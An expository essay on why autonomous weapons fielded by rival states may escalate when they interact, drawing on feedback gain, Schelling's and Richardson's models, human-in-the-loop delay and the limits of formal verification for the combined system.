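# Keeping rival nations' autonomous weapons stable when each side builds its own: the engineering problem

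## Two forces, one system: the problem and its terms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Several states are developing such weapons, most of them drones, and each designs and tests its own in secret. If two hostile states field them within reach of each other, each force reacts to the other, and these reactions can follow one another faster than a person can read a screen. The course of the encounter then depends on both designs. The engineering problem is how to keep the two forces stable when nobody has designed, tested or even seen the combined system.

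Suppose two states are in a crisis over a stretch of sea, and each has a swarm of armed drones on patrol there. The drones in a swarm coordinate through shared software instead of each having a pilot. The swarms are flying 100 metres apart when a fault makes several drones on one side turn sharply towards the other, closing at 100 metres a second. The other side's software has one second to classify the turn as an attack or an accident, and to hold, evade or fire. If it fires, the first side's software must classify real shots, which are even harder to interpret as an accident. A battle could start this way even though neither government wanted one and every machine, apart from the first fault, worked as its makers intended.

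The two swarms react to each other, and together they form a *combined system*. Each side follows a *response rule*, the software or doctrine that determines how it responds to what it observes of the other. Strategists would call the battle in the example *inadvertent escalation*, a rise in violence that results from deliberate acts, here the deployments and the programming, by people who did not foresee or intend it.

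### From ship defences to weapons that search

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows a 2012 Pentagon directive and covers a wide range of machines. At the simple end are guns such as the American Phalanx, which has defended ships against incoming missiles since the 1970s. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer call such defences automatic. They describe machines that stand still or ride on a ship or trailer, repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, and fire at objects, not people. At the other end would be a weapon that roams open terrain for a long time, attacks several kinds of target and perhaps learns as it goes. The border between the two is blurred, since a defence that automatically fires back at the source of incoming shells is already attacking something other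 than the shells.

A second scale describes how much control the human operator still has. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes three positions: a human "in the loop" must approve before the machine acts, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither in time. He places much of the risk in the time between a machine starting to go wrong and somebody correcting it. The supervisor of the swarm in the example is nominally on the loop but cannot intervene in time, and so is effectively out of it.

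Supervised defensive systems have been common for years. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) reports that over 30 nations operated them. Weapons that search for targets also predate the recent debate. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into a target it finds. It searches for radars whose positions were unknown at launch. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) surveys loitering munitions and finds at least 24 models in 16 countries by 2024. The survey also cautions that makers and governments are vague about what the targeting software can do and whether anyone has used the unsupervised modes in combat, so any such count should be read with care.

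The war in Ukraine has advanced the technology without resolving that doubt. The Bumblebee drone attacks on its own once a person has picked the target, as Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reported in March 2026. In June a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told *New Scientist* that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has proved that account, or the claims about a drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. States have at least moved closer to a shared vocabulary. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts described these weapons much as the Pentagon does, as systems that identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. As of late 2026, both halves of a combined system exist in crude form, but no documented case shows the two fighting each other at machine speed.

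### What "stable" can mean

In control engineering, a system is stable if it settles after a disturbance, as a ship comes upright after a wave. When two machines react to each other, their stability depends on *gain*, the strength of a response relative to the action that provoked it. A machine with a gain of 1.2 responds to each action with one 20 per cent stronger.

Alexander Velez-Green's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Defense One, 2015) retells a case from online bookselling that shows how gains combine. Two sellers on Amazon had left the price of a biology textbook to software. One program always set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first one's, to undercut it slightly. Together, the two rules raised the price by about 27 per cent with each round of adjustment. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after about 52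 rounds, and the textbook's price did pass $23 million in April 2011. The undercutting rule would be harmless against most competitors. The price ran away because of how the two rules interacted, so neither seller could have found the problem by inspecting only their own program.

*Crisis stability* is a term from nuclear strategy. In 1985, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment defined it as the degree to which the characteristics of the forces reduce the incentive to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis (quoted in Altmann and Sauer). For autonomous weapons, it means that neither side gains by striking first and a false alarm does not grow into fighting. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes the broader idea of strategic stability in a similar way, as a condition in which war can still happen but only because someone chose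 it.

*Arms-race stability* plays out over years rather than seconds. It fails when one side deploys weapons, the other deploys its own to counter them, and the first responds with a larger deployment.

These properties can conflict. A rule of massive retaliation gives the enemy a good reason not to attack deliberately, which helps crisis stability, but its high gain also turns a false alarm into a disaster. If both forces have mild response rules, a skirmish will die down, but the prospect of a mild response may tempt one side to strike first. Some autonomous systems could calm a crisis. Scharre and colleagues suggest that automated air and missile defences might make attack less attractive. The arms race makes crises less stable by shortening reaction times. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines,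 except in fields such as cyber defence where events already move faster than humans can react. He conceded that the country might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to delegate.

A *flash war* is fighting that starts or grows through machine reactions faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading helped sink American share prices within minutes. Velez-Green used the term in an essay of April 2015, possibly for the first time, and Scharre (2016) used it in a CNAS press note the following January. In Velez-Green's example, two countries have network defences that hit back automatically. Country A breaks into B's networks to steal information. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences respond. As the exchange grows, it crosses preset limits that widen the retaliation to new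 networks.

Velez-Green adds that even if people notice early and want to stop, the side that stops first is exposed to attack by the other, so slowing the machines down would not by itself end the fighting. Stock exchanges handle runaway trading with a *circuit breaker*, a rule or device that halts all parties' automated activity once it passes a set limit. A circuit breaker for a flash war would have to apply to both armies.

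### Two kinds of verification

Engineers and diplomats mean different things by "verification". *System verification* means showing, by proof or test, that a system meets its specification. *Treaty verification* means checking that another state keeps an agreement. A state could fully verify that its own drones meet their specification and still learn nothing about its rival's drones.

Treaty verification is unusually hard for autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer write that the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may come down to a checkbox on an operator's screen. Inspectors could not detect this difference by counting or measuring the aircraft. Altmann and Sauer also argue that no state would let foreigners read the software that runs its weapons, and that a state that did could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

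Secrecy also hinders verification of the combined system, because the verifier needs both sides' response rules. Rivals have a sound military reason to withhold theirs. An enemy can exploit a machine's predictable behaviour, for instance by luring it into firing at the wrong thing, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Any proposal for rivals to share test data has to deal with the risk that information that would help an engineer predict an encounter would also help an enemy win it.

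### Ordinary safety engineering and its hidden assumption

Engineers follow a routine to make dangerous machines acceptably safe, and its main steps are much the same for aircraft, reactors and railways. The right-hand column shows what happens to each step when the machine is a combined system whose two owners are hostile to each other.

| Step | What engineers do | With two rival owners |
|---|---|---|
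| Specification | Write down what the whole system must do and must never do | **Assumes one authority.** Each state specifies its own half; nobody specifies the pair |
| Hazard analysis | List the ways the system could cause harm and trace each to its causes | **Assumes one authority in part.** Some causes lie in a response rule that the rival keeps secret |
| Component test | Try each part against its own specification | Works as usual for each state's own weapons |
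| Integration test | Run the parts together and watch how they interact | **Assumes one authority.** Both states would have to bring their real weapons |
| Incident reports | Collect failures and near misses from use | **Assumes one authority.** Each side holds half the record and has reasons to hide it |
| Correction | Change the design and repeat the tests | **Assumes one authority.** Each state can change only its own half, and the rival's next software update alters the whole without notice |

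Only the component test remains fully usable. The integration test for a combined system would be a *joint test*, a trial in which both real systems meet before use. A state working alone can test its system only against a model of its opponent, built from intelligence and guesswork, so the reliability of the result depends on the accuracy of the model.

The routine has limits even where one owner controls everything. Scharre argues that the parts of a complex weapon can interact with each other and with their surroundings in too many ways for anyone to verify the weapon's behaviour under all conditions. Testing makes failures rarer, but with enough use some will still happen. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such failures "normal accidents". Everyone who runs a nuclear power station wants it to work safely, whereas a weapon also has an enemy who is trying to make it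 fail by feeding it false data, hacking it, or forcing a pace too fast for anyone to have complete information.

### Altmann and Sauer's prediction

Altmann and Sauer connect these difficulties to the risk of war. A link to a human operator can delay a response by up to a few seconds, and human deliberation can take minutes. In a fight between swarms, either delay may mean defeat, so militaries have a strong incentive to let software control the reaction. If two such swarms were close together in a severe crisis, the software on each side would have to respond to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or, if waiting could mean losing the whole swarm, by counter-attacking. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could trigger that response.

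Because of the nature of military conflict, they write, these interactions "could not be tested or trained for beforehand", and nobody can work out all the possible outcomes in advance. The encounter is therefore unpredictable, and it could turn a crisis into a war or make an existing war more violent.

Lastly, nothing outside the two forces would stop it. When US and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms during the Cold War, people had between ten minutes and several hours to check them, depending on the weapon, and from the 1960s they also had a hotline between Moscow and Washington. The hotline is a *confidence-building measure*, a step short of arms limits that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. Two hostile states have no equivalent of the stock exchange authority that can suspend trading for everyone. In Scharre's words, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Altmann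 and Sauer limit the claim to opponents who both have such weapons, because the mechanism cannot operate against an enemy without them.

The point about authority is hard to dispute. The point about testing holds for joint tests, since two states close to war are unlikely to share their swarms, but it is too strong if it means that a state can learn nothing from trials against a model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, went further and called the interactions between deployed military AI systems "impossible to model" (EFF 2018), which is also an assertion rather than a finding.

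The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from "unpredictable" to "likely to escalate". Two swarms programmed to scatter at every scare would be very hard to predict in detail, but the scare would still die down. Escalation requires response rules that amplify the initial disturbance, so much depends on whether fear of losing the swarm drives militaries to programme counter-attack over evasion. The civilian cases that Altmann and Sauer cite, the textbook and the flash crash, show that interacting programs can spiral out of control, but not what armies would choose to build.

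Horowitz, writing mainly about nuclear forces, gives reasons to expect caution. Militaries want systems that work, leaders dislike limiting their own choices about escalation, and doubts about whether anyone can fully validate such systems already slow their adoption in the American armed forces. These are fair reasons to doubt that generals will rush untested software into the field. They are less reassuring about how two rival systems will interact, because a weapon can pass every test its owner sets, and so count as one that works, but still have a response rule that escalates out of control when it meets the rival's. Horowitz himself says that the evidence for an empirical assessment of AI and strategic stability is lacking.

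Altmann and Sauer also wrote as advocates of a ban on these weapons and as members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. That does not make their argument wrong, but it was a prediction, made in 2017, and no documented war has yet tested it. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, particularly on how much a state can learn about an encounter without a joint test and how much gain real response rules are likely to have.

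## Mathematical models of two automated forces reacting to each other

In the simplest model of an encounter between two automated forces, the gains of the two response rules together determine whether an incident dies down or grows.

### Two stable halves, one unstable pair

A response rule is stable by itself if a limited provocation draws a limited reply. A machine with a gain of 1.2, meaning that its reply is 1.2 times as large as the provocation, answers a single shot once and then stops, because nothing provokes it further. Its owner could repeat this test a thousand times without seeing runaway escalation. But if the target is a second machine that also shoots back, each reply becomes the next provocation.

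Call the two gains g₁ and g₂. A round trip consists of a reply by one side and the other side's reply to that, and it multiplies the force by g₁ × g₂. The exchange dies out if

g₁ × g₂ < 1

and with constant gains like these it keeps growing if the product is above 1. Control engineers call this the *small-gain condition*. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, derived stability conditions from the gain around a loop for a much wider class of systems, including those whose behaviour changes over time. The runaway textbook price on Amazon followed the same arithmetic, with a product of about 1.27.

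In a hypothetical example, two states each build a swarm with a gain of 1.2. Each tests its swarm against a simulated opponent with a gain of 0.5, its best guess at the rival's gain. The product in the test is 0.6, so every simulated incident fades and both swarms pass. When the real swarms meet, the product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so incidents grow.

| Round trips | Size of the incident in each side's test (product 0.6) | Size when the real swarms meet (product 1.44) |
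|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 38 |

Ten round trips consist of twenty replies, so at one second a reply, the incident grows to 38 times its first size in 20 seconds. At ten minutes a reply, the same growth takes 200 minutes, long enough for two governments to find out what is happening and telephone each other. Both test results were accurate for an opponent with a gain of 0.5, but the guess about the rival was wrong, and more testing against the same simulated opponent could not have exposed the error.

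### Richardson's arms race and Schelling's burglar

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson applied equations of this kind to arms races in the 1930s. If x and y are the armaments of two states, his model is

dx/dt = ky − ax + c
dy/dt = mx − by + d

Here k and m measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, a and b measure how strongly expense and fatigue hold it back, and c and d represent lasting grievances. If the second state holds its armaments constant, the first stops building when x = (k/a)y + c/a, so it eventually adds k/a units for each extra unit its rival has. The ratio k/a is the first state's gain, and m/b is the second's. The race levels off if (k/a) × (m/b) < 1, which is the small-gain condition again.

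Richardson's model describes an arms race that unfolds over years, which gives restraints time to work. For example, parliaments resist paying for another battleship. In an exchange that lasts 20 seconds, nobody has time to weigh the expense, and the closest equivalent restraint is running out of ammunition.

The economist Schelling (1960) asks in *The Strategy of Conflict* whether fear alone could produce a war that neither side wanted. He starts with a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other will shoot first, or that the other fears the same of him, and so on.

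Schelling first treated this as a game between two calculating players. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. He adds a probability p that the other side will attack although it ought not to, through irrationality or a mistake. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) − 0.5p, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − p). Waiting is better when p is below 0.5.

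Schelling was looking for fears that feed on each other, but this game did not produce them. If both probabilities are below one half, neither player attacks on purpose, and each knows this of the other, so fear of the other's fear adds no reason to attack. If either probability is above one half, both attack at once. The result depends on Schelling's stated assumption that both players can see both probabilities, which two states with secret software cannot do.

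His second model produced the spiral he was looking for. In it, each side adjusts a warning system instead of deciding outright whether to attack. The system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or fail to recognize a real bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A side that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack lowers the amount of evidence it requires before retaliating. This makes a mistaken attack more likely, which gives the rival reason to do the same.

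Let s₁ be the amount by which the first side raises its own probability of mistaken attack when the rival's rises by one small unit, and let s₂ be the corresponding amount for the rival. The two probabilities settle only if s₁ × s₂ < 1. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) traces this condition to the models of national income that Schelling trained on as a young economist, in which an initial increase in spending causes further spending in the same way.

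Wilson points out that each side in the model adjusts as if the other's setting were fixed, an assumption that is wrong every time because the other side is adjusting too. A developer who tunes a swarm against a fixed simulated opponent makes the same assumption.

Analysts can use these models to work out what follows from given gains, but not to find out how large the gains of real states are. Schelling's model contained no measured slopes. Yet in 1961 he advised the Kennedy administration that, in a limited nuclear war over Berlin, the selective use of nuclear weapons could impress the Soviet leaders with the risk of general war. Wilson attributes this advice to Schelling's trust that a stable system would absorb the shock. If Wilson is right, his advice is an alarming example of how much confidence a tidy stability condition can inspire.

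### The price of not knowing the rival's gain

A state that knows its rival's gain can work out how strongly it may respond. For example, if the rival's gain is 0.5, any gain below 2 keeps the product of the two gains under 1. If the state knows only that the rival's gain could be as high as 3, it must keep its own below one third, which is a sixth of the earlier limit.

That is a weak response to an attack, because if the rival destroys nine drones, the swarm may destroy fewer than three in return. A rival that discovered this could probe or raid, expecting to destroy more than it lost.

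Sacks (2023), a captain in the US Marine Corps Reserve, imagines in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that fire at anything that comes within a set distance. He considers the blockade most stable when the weapons reliably fire and the rival knows they will, because a rational attacker then stays away. It deters less well if the owner has hidden the tests that would make the threat believable, and Sacks observes that both Washington and Beijing put secrecy first. Even if the rival fully understands the threat, the weapons would fire on a ship that came too close because of a navigation error, just as they would on an invading force.

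One solution is to separate the speed of the response from its strength. The software could have a low gain, enough to defend the swarm, while a government that takes hours to decide keeps the threat of heavy retaliation. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted strategic forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash. This works for forces that can survive a first strike, but it is less convincing for the swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe, which may be lost if they are not used at once.

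The limit of one third may also be stricter than necessary. The small-gain condition guarantees that a loop settles when the product is below 1, but a loop with a larger product may settle too. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) note that in many situations the condition cannot determine stability. One reason is that it accounts for the strength of a reaction but not its direction. Two swarms that retreat sharply from every scare react strongly, but each retreat removes the cause of the next one. A state could therefore allow itself a stronger response if it were sure that its rival's software evades instead of counter-attacking, but the rival keeps that software secret.

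Rivals could in principle agree to reduce their gains together. Schelling shows that both sides in his model would be better off with less sensitive warning systems. He thought such an agreement would be difficult because neither side can observe the other's setting, which lies largely in the criteria for some future decision and only partly in equipment an inspector could examine. He suggested that the richer side might do better to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system, so that the enemy could reduce false alarms without becoming easier to surprise. He added that some improvements could instead lead a side to choose a setting with more false alarms than before.

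### False alarms, delay and thresholds

A false alarm can start an exchange. In a loop whose product p is below 1, a side's actions add up to 1/(1 − p) times its first action. That is 2.5 times for a product of 0.6, 10 times for 0.9 and 100 times for 0.99. A pair of forces can therefore meet the small-gain condition and still turn a small error into a large exchange if the product is close to 1.

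The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose a swarm's software misreads something as an attack once in 1,000 hours of patrol, a rate that might look acceptable in a test report. A fleet that flies twenty ten-hour patrols a day would then have a false alarm every five days on average. If the product is 1.44, each false alarm within reach of the rival starts a fight that escalates.

Delay has a limited effect on whether an exchange grows. If the product is below 1, the exchange dies out however long the replies take, and in the example with a product of 1.44, slow replies only postpone the growth. Delay does harm when one side tries to stop. If a swarm ceases fire but the other side's sensors need three seconds to confirm it, software that replies once a second will send about three more salvos, giving the first swarm new fire to answer.

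The gains so far have been constant, which Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) describe as a very special case. More general theory lets the gain vary with the size of the signal, as it probably would in real response rules, since programmers are likely to include thresholds. Suppose that both swarms ignore any provocation smaller than 2 and answer the rest with a gain of 1.2. An incident of size 1 ends immediately, but one of size 2 draws a reply of 2.4, then one of 2.9, and the replies keep growing. Tests that used only incidents smaller than 2 would miss this escalation.

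Thresholds can also raise the gain partway through a fight, as in Velez-Green's example of cyber defences that widen their retaliation once an attack passes a preset limit. No force can fire more than it carries, so its response has a ceiling. If forces respond only above a threshold and are limited by this ceiling, small incidents die out and larger ones escalate until they reach a level set by the size of the arsenals.

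### What a human pause changes

Putting a person into the loop slows it down. If that person always approves the software's proposed reply, only the timing changes, and an exchange with a product of 1.44 still grows to 38 times its initial size. A pause makes the pair more stable when the person sometimes chooses a weaker reply or none.

When there are many decisions, even a modest amount of such restraint greatly reduces the chance that every reply goes ahead. If an officer has to approve each of ten replies and holds fire one time in five, the chance that all ten go ahead is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If officers on both sides each have ten such decisions, the chance that all twenty go ahead is about 1 per cent. This calculation treats the decisions as independent, which overstates the officers' restraint, because by the eighth reply they have seen seven attacks and find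 it harder to hold fire.

The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes two cases in which people in this role produced different results. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone over the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States instead launched cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. The delay before the strike was useful because someone used it to choose a weaker response.

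In February 2018 Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended after Russia intervened. People decided to retaliate, and each step went further than the one before. The Forge calls this uncontrolled escalation, which seems too strong for an exchange that stopped after a few rounds, but the episode shows that human decisions do not guarantee a gain below 1.

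A pause on one side can be enough to stop an exchange. If officers cut their side's average gain from 1.2 to 0.5 and the rival's stays at 1.2, the product falls to 0.6 and the exchange fades, even if no one on the rival's side intervenes. But the side that pauses takes losses while it waits if the rival's machines keep firing. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is a way to halt all sides. The arithmetic supports this where people mostly approve what the machine proposes, but not as a general rule, because enough human restraint on one side can stop a two-sided exchange.

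The rival also has to be able to see the pause. Wilson describes the "fail-safe" procedure that the US Air Force adopted in the late 1950s. On an early warning, its bombers would take off, fly to a set point and continue to their targets only if they received a special order. For the Americans, this put a human decision between the alarm and the attack. In April 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets might sight each other over the Arctic and each take the other as proof that war had begun. Soviet radar would have shown the American bombers approaching, but not their orders to wait.

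### Missiles, fuel and magazines

One objection is that even if software decides in a millisecond, weapons take time to arrive, and they run out. A missile that flies one kilometre a second needs 100 seconds to cross 100 kilometres, so twenty replies at that range would take more than half an hour. Against a long-range attack, a defender usually gains little by responding much faster than the weapons arrive, and has good reason to use the time to check that the attack is real. More automation might help, since software that compares several independent sensors could dismiss a false alarm sooner.

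Travel time limits the speed of a fight, and the supply of munitions limits its size. If the unit in the earlier illustration is one munition and each swarm has fifty, then with a product of 1.44 the side that fired first runs out in the eighth round trip, sixteen seconds after the first shot. Small drones have further limits. According to Altmann and Sauer, drones measuring tens of centimetres can carry a few hundred grams at most and have little power on board, though larger aircraft could carry them close to their targets.

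The objection succeeds against the idea of a large war fought entirely at machine speed. It is much weaker at short range, where the two swarms 100 metres apart can be in contact within a second, and in cyberspace, where an attack has almost no travel time and its program can be copied. Sixteen seconds of fighting may also be enough to start a slower war. Suppose that the two governments ignore any incident smaller than 10 and answer larger ones with a gain above 1. They would have ignored the original stray shot, of size 1, but after the automated exchange they face a battle in which one side has fired fifty munitions and the other about forty-eight.

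It is uncertain how strongly governments would respond to a battle between machines. The Forge cites war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which players retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. If real governments behave like this, the slower loop has a lower gain when only drones are lost, and the fight might end once the machines are gone. The Forge itself argues that drones also tempt leaders into provocations they would not risk with a pilot on board. In the model, drones would then lower the gain but increase the number of incidents, and the net effect could be stabilizing or destabilizing.

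The response would probably be stronger if the fast exchange damaged systems that a government uses to judge the situation. Altmann and Sauer point out that swarms could attack antennas, sensors and the command systems of nuclear forces, and that this possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. A cyber exchange could reach such systems even if neither side targeted them. A government that lost part of its warning network this way might mistake the loss for preparation for a first strike, and would have fewer working sensors with which to correct the mistake.

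## What can and cannot be proved about the combined system

In the simplest models, whether an incident grows depends on two numbers, but real response rules are programs that steer moving aircraft and often contain trained neural networks. *Formal verification*, the most demanding form of system verification, is the attempt to prove how such designs will behave.

### A model, a property and every case

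To verify a design formally, an engineer needs a model, which describes exactly how the system can pass from one state to the next, and a property, such as "no drone fires after the order to stop". The engineer must then prove that no sequence of steps in the model breaks the property. Unlike a test, the proof covers runs that nobody thought to try. This matters particularly for neural networks, whose inputs vary continuously. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even that many could not prove that a neural network in the same role had no faults between the tested points.

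Engineers have used the method on a complete piece of real software. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), always follows its specification. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written assembly code were correct. On some processors the proof now covers the binary code too, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly and correctly working hardware among its assumptions. The project considers such a list an advantage, because people have to trust a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. With a weapon, an enemy could use the same list to choose where to attack. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, notes that the hardware assumption includes that nobody has tampered with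 it.

Swarms have too many states to check one by one. Suppose each drone is in one of ten states, such as patrolling, evading or firing. Two drones then have 100 joint states and 200 drones have 10²⁰⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A rival swarm of the same size raises the total to 10⁴⁰⁰. Engineers reduce these numbers by *abstraction*, replacing the model with a smaller one that keeps only what the property being proved depends on. If the 200 drones are interchangeable, engineers need to record only how many are in each state, which leaves about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ combinations. If the property concerns only how many drones have fired, 201 cases remain.

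A proof about the small model carries over to the real swarm if the small model allows everything the real swarm can do. It usually allows more, and then the check warns of dangers that do not exist. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes this problem in small drones that each calculate a box showing where they could be over the next few seconds. When the software had one millisecond, the boxes of two drones overlapped, which indicated a possible collision. When it had 50 milliseconds, it produced tighter boxes for the same two drones that did not overlap.

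### Proving two halves separately

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* lets engineers prove something about a pair of components without searching all their joint states. Its basic statement, in the notation of *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), is ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that component M has property P as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption A. To prove that two components M₁ and M₂ together have property P, an engineer takes two steps:

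1. Prove ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, so that P holds whenever the surroundings of M₁ satisfy A.
2. Prove that M₂ satisfies A.

Because M₂ makes up the surroundings of M₁, the pair has property P.

Suppose North and South each own a swarm, and the goal is to prove that neither swarm ever fires. North's engineers prove that their swarm never fires unless South's has already fired, and South's engineers prove the equivalent about theirs. At the start, neither swarm has fired. If neither has fired up to a given second, neither fires in the next one, so neither ever fires. The argument looks circular, since each swarm holds fire only because the other does, but it is valid because each proof relies only on what the other swarm did earlier. Other circular arguments are not valid, and *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) lists circularity among the known difficulties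 of the method, along with finding suitable assumptions.

Cooperating machines can check for possible collisions with each other in flight. In the experiments of Phillips and colleagues, each of eight drones broadcast the box of positions it could reach in the next four seconds, and every drone compared the others' boxes with its own. A check took about half a second, most of it for broadcasting. The drones avoided all collisions outdoors, despite wind, GPS errors and lost radio messages.

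### When the other half belongs to an enemy

If South is hostile, North cannot take the second step, because it would have to prove something about software that South keeps secret and can change. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) notes that even for ordinary software, nobody can establish whether an assumption about the surroundings holds until those surroundings are fixed. Both states may then have correct proofs that do not apply when their systems meet, just as the two swarms with gains of 1.2 passed their tests against a milder opponent than the one they met.

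South also has a reason to break North's assumption. When engineers in one company write two components, they will want to fix any accidental violation, but South will look for violations that help it win. *Abstraction and Learning* explains that, for any component with finitely many states, an algorithm can construct the *weakest assumption*, the least that the surroundings must satisfy for the property to hold. This would show North exactly which behaviour by South its proof depends on, but if South obtained the result, it would know how to make the swarm fail.

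Sokolsky and colleagues propose proving the component in advance, then using a monitor during use to check the assumption the proof depends on. The proof applies as long as the assumption holds, and the monitor raises an alarm if it fails. Their example is a small program that adds up the distance travelled from a series of GPS readings. One version reads the input number by number and the other reads it line by line. If each reading also includes altitude, the number-by-number version misreads the input and the monitor probably raises an alarm, while the line-by-line version ignores the extra figure and still works. But if the line breaks disappear, the line-by-line version reads only the first point and calculates a wrong distance, and the monitor raises no alarm.

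An enemy would search for violations that the monitor misses. Even a timely alarm only signals that the proof no longer applies, so the swarm needs a fallback that is safe without the assumption, such as ceasing fire and withdrawing. But if the fallback is to withdraw, South could drive North's swarm away at any time by violating the assumption on purpose.

North could instead assume the worst about every hostile drone, but this quickly makes a check useless. A hostile drone will not broadcast its box. If it can fly at 100 metres a second in any direction, it could be anywhere within 400 metres after four seconds. A swarm 100 metres away that looked four seconds ahead would therefore constantly detect a possible collision.

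### What the impossibility results rule out

Even if both sides shared their designs, there would be mathematical limits on what anyone could prove. A drone combines separate modes, such as patrolling and evading, with quantities that change continuously, such as position and fuel. Computer scientists model this combination as a *hybrid automaton*, and the basic safety question is whether it can ever get from its starting state to a bad one.

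*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) identified a class of models for which an algorithm can always answer the question. In this class, each quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range, like the water level in a tank that rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a second or falls by 2 to 4. The model must never compare two quantities whose rates have different ranges, and it must reset a quantity whenever the range of its rate changes. Relaxing either restriction makes the question *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model in the wider class. Even adding a single stopwatch to a model that otherwise contains only ordinary clocks can make the question undecidable. A drone that switches from patrolling to evading changes its speed but keeps its position, so the obvious model of it breaks the reset rule.

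As a result, nobody can build a tool that takes any two weapon designs, modelled in this general way, and always returns a correct verdict. But a proof may still exist for a particular pair. *Hybrid Automata*, by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, presents two procedures that can verify individual systems, although neither is certain to finish. Engineers can also replace a drone's exact motion with a wider range of motion that falls within the decidable class. If the wider model never reaches a bad state, neither does the drone.

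Neural networks pose a different difficulty. Many consist of *ReLUs*, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can quickly confirm a counterexample, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network.

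In practice, the program Reluplex did much better than the worst case. Its developers applied it to 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together form a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property limited the score a network gives to the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, using about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million case distinctions, and ran out of time on the other four. Often it had to settle the cases for only about a tenth of the ReLUs, and the rest followed. All ten properties they checked concern the advice one aircraft receives at one moment, but whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on how both fly afterwards.

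A third group of results concerns planning. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that share a goal but each see only part of the situation. Even for a few agents, no algorithm can find the best joint plan in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

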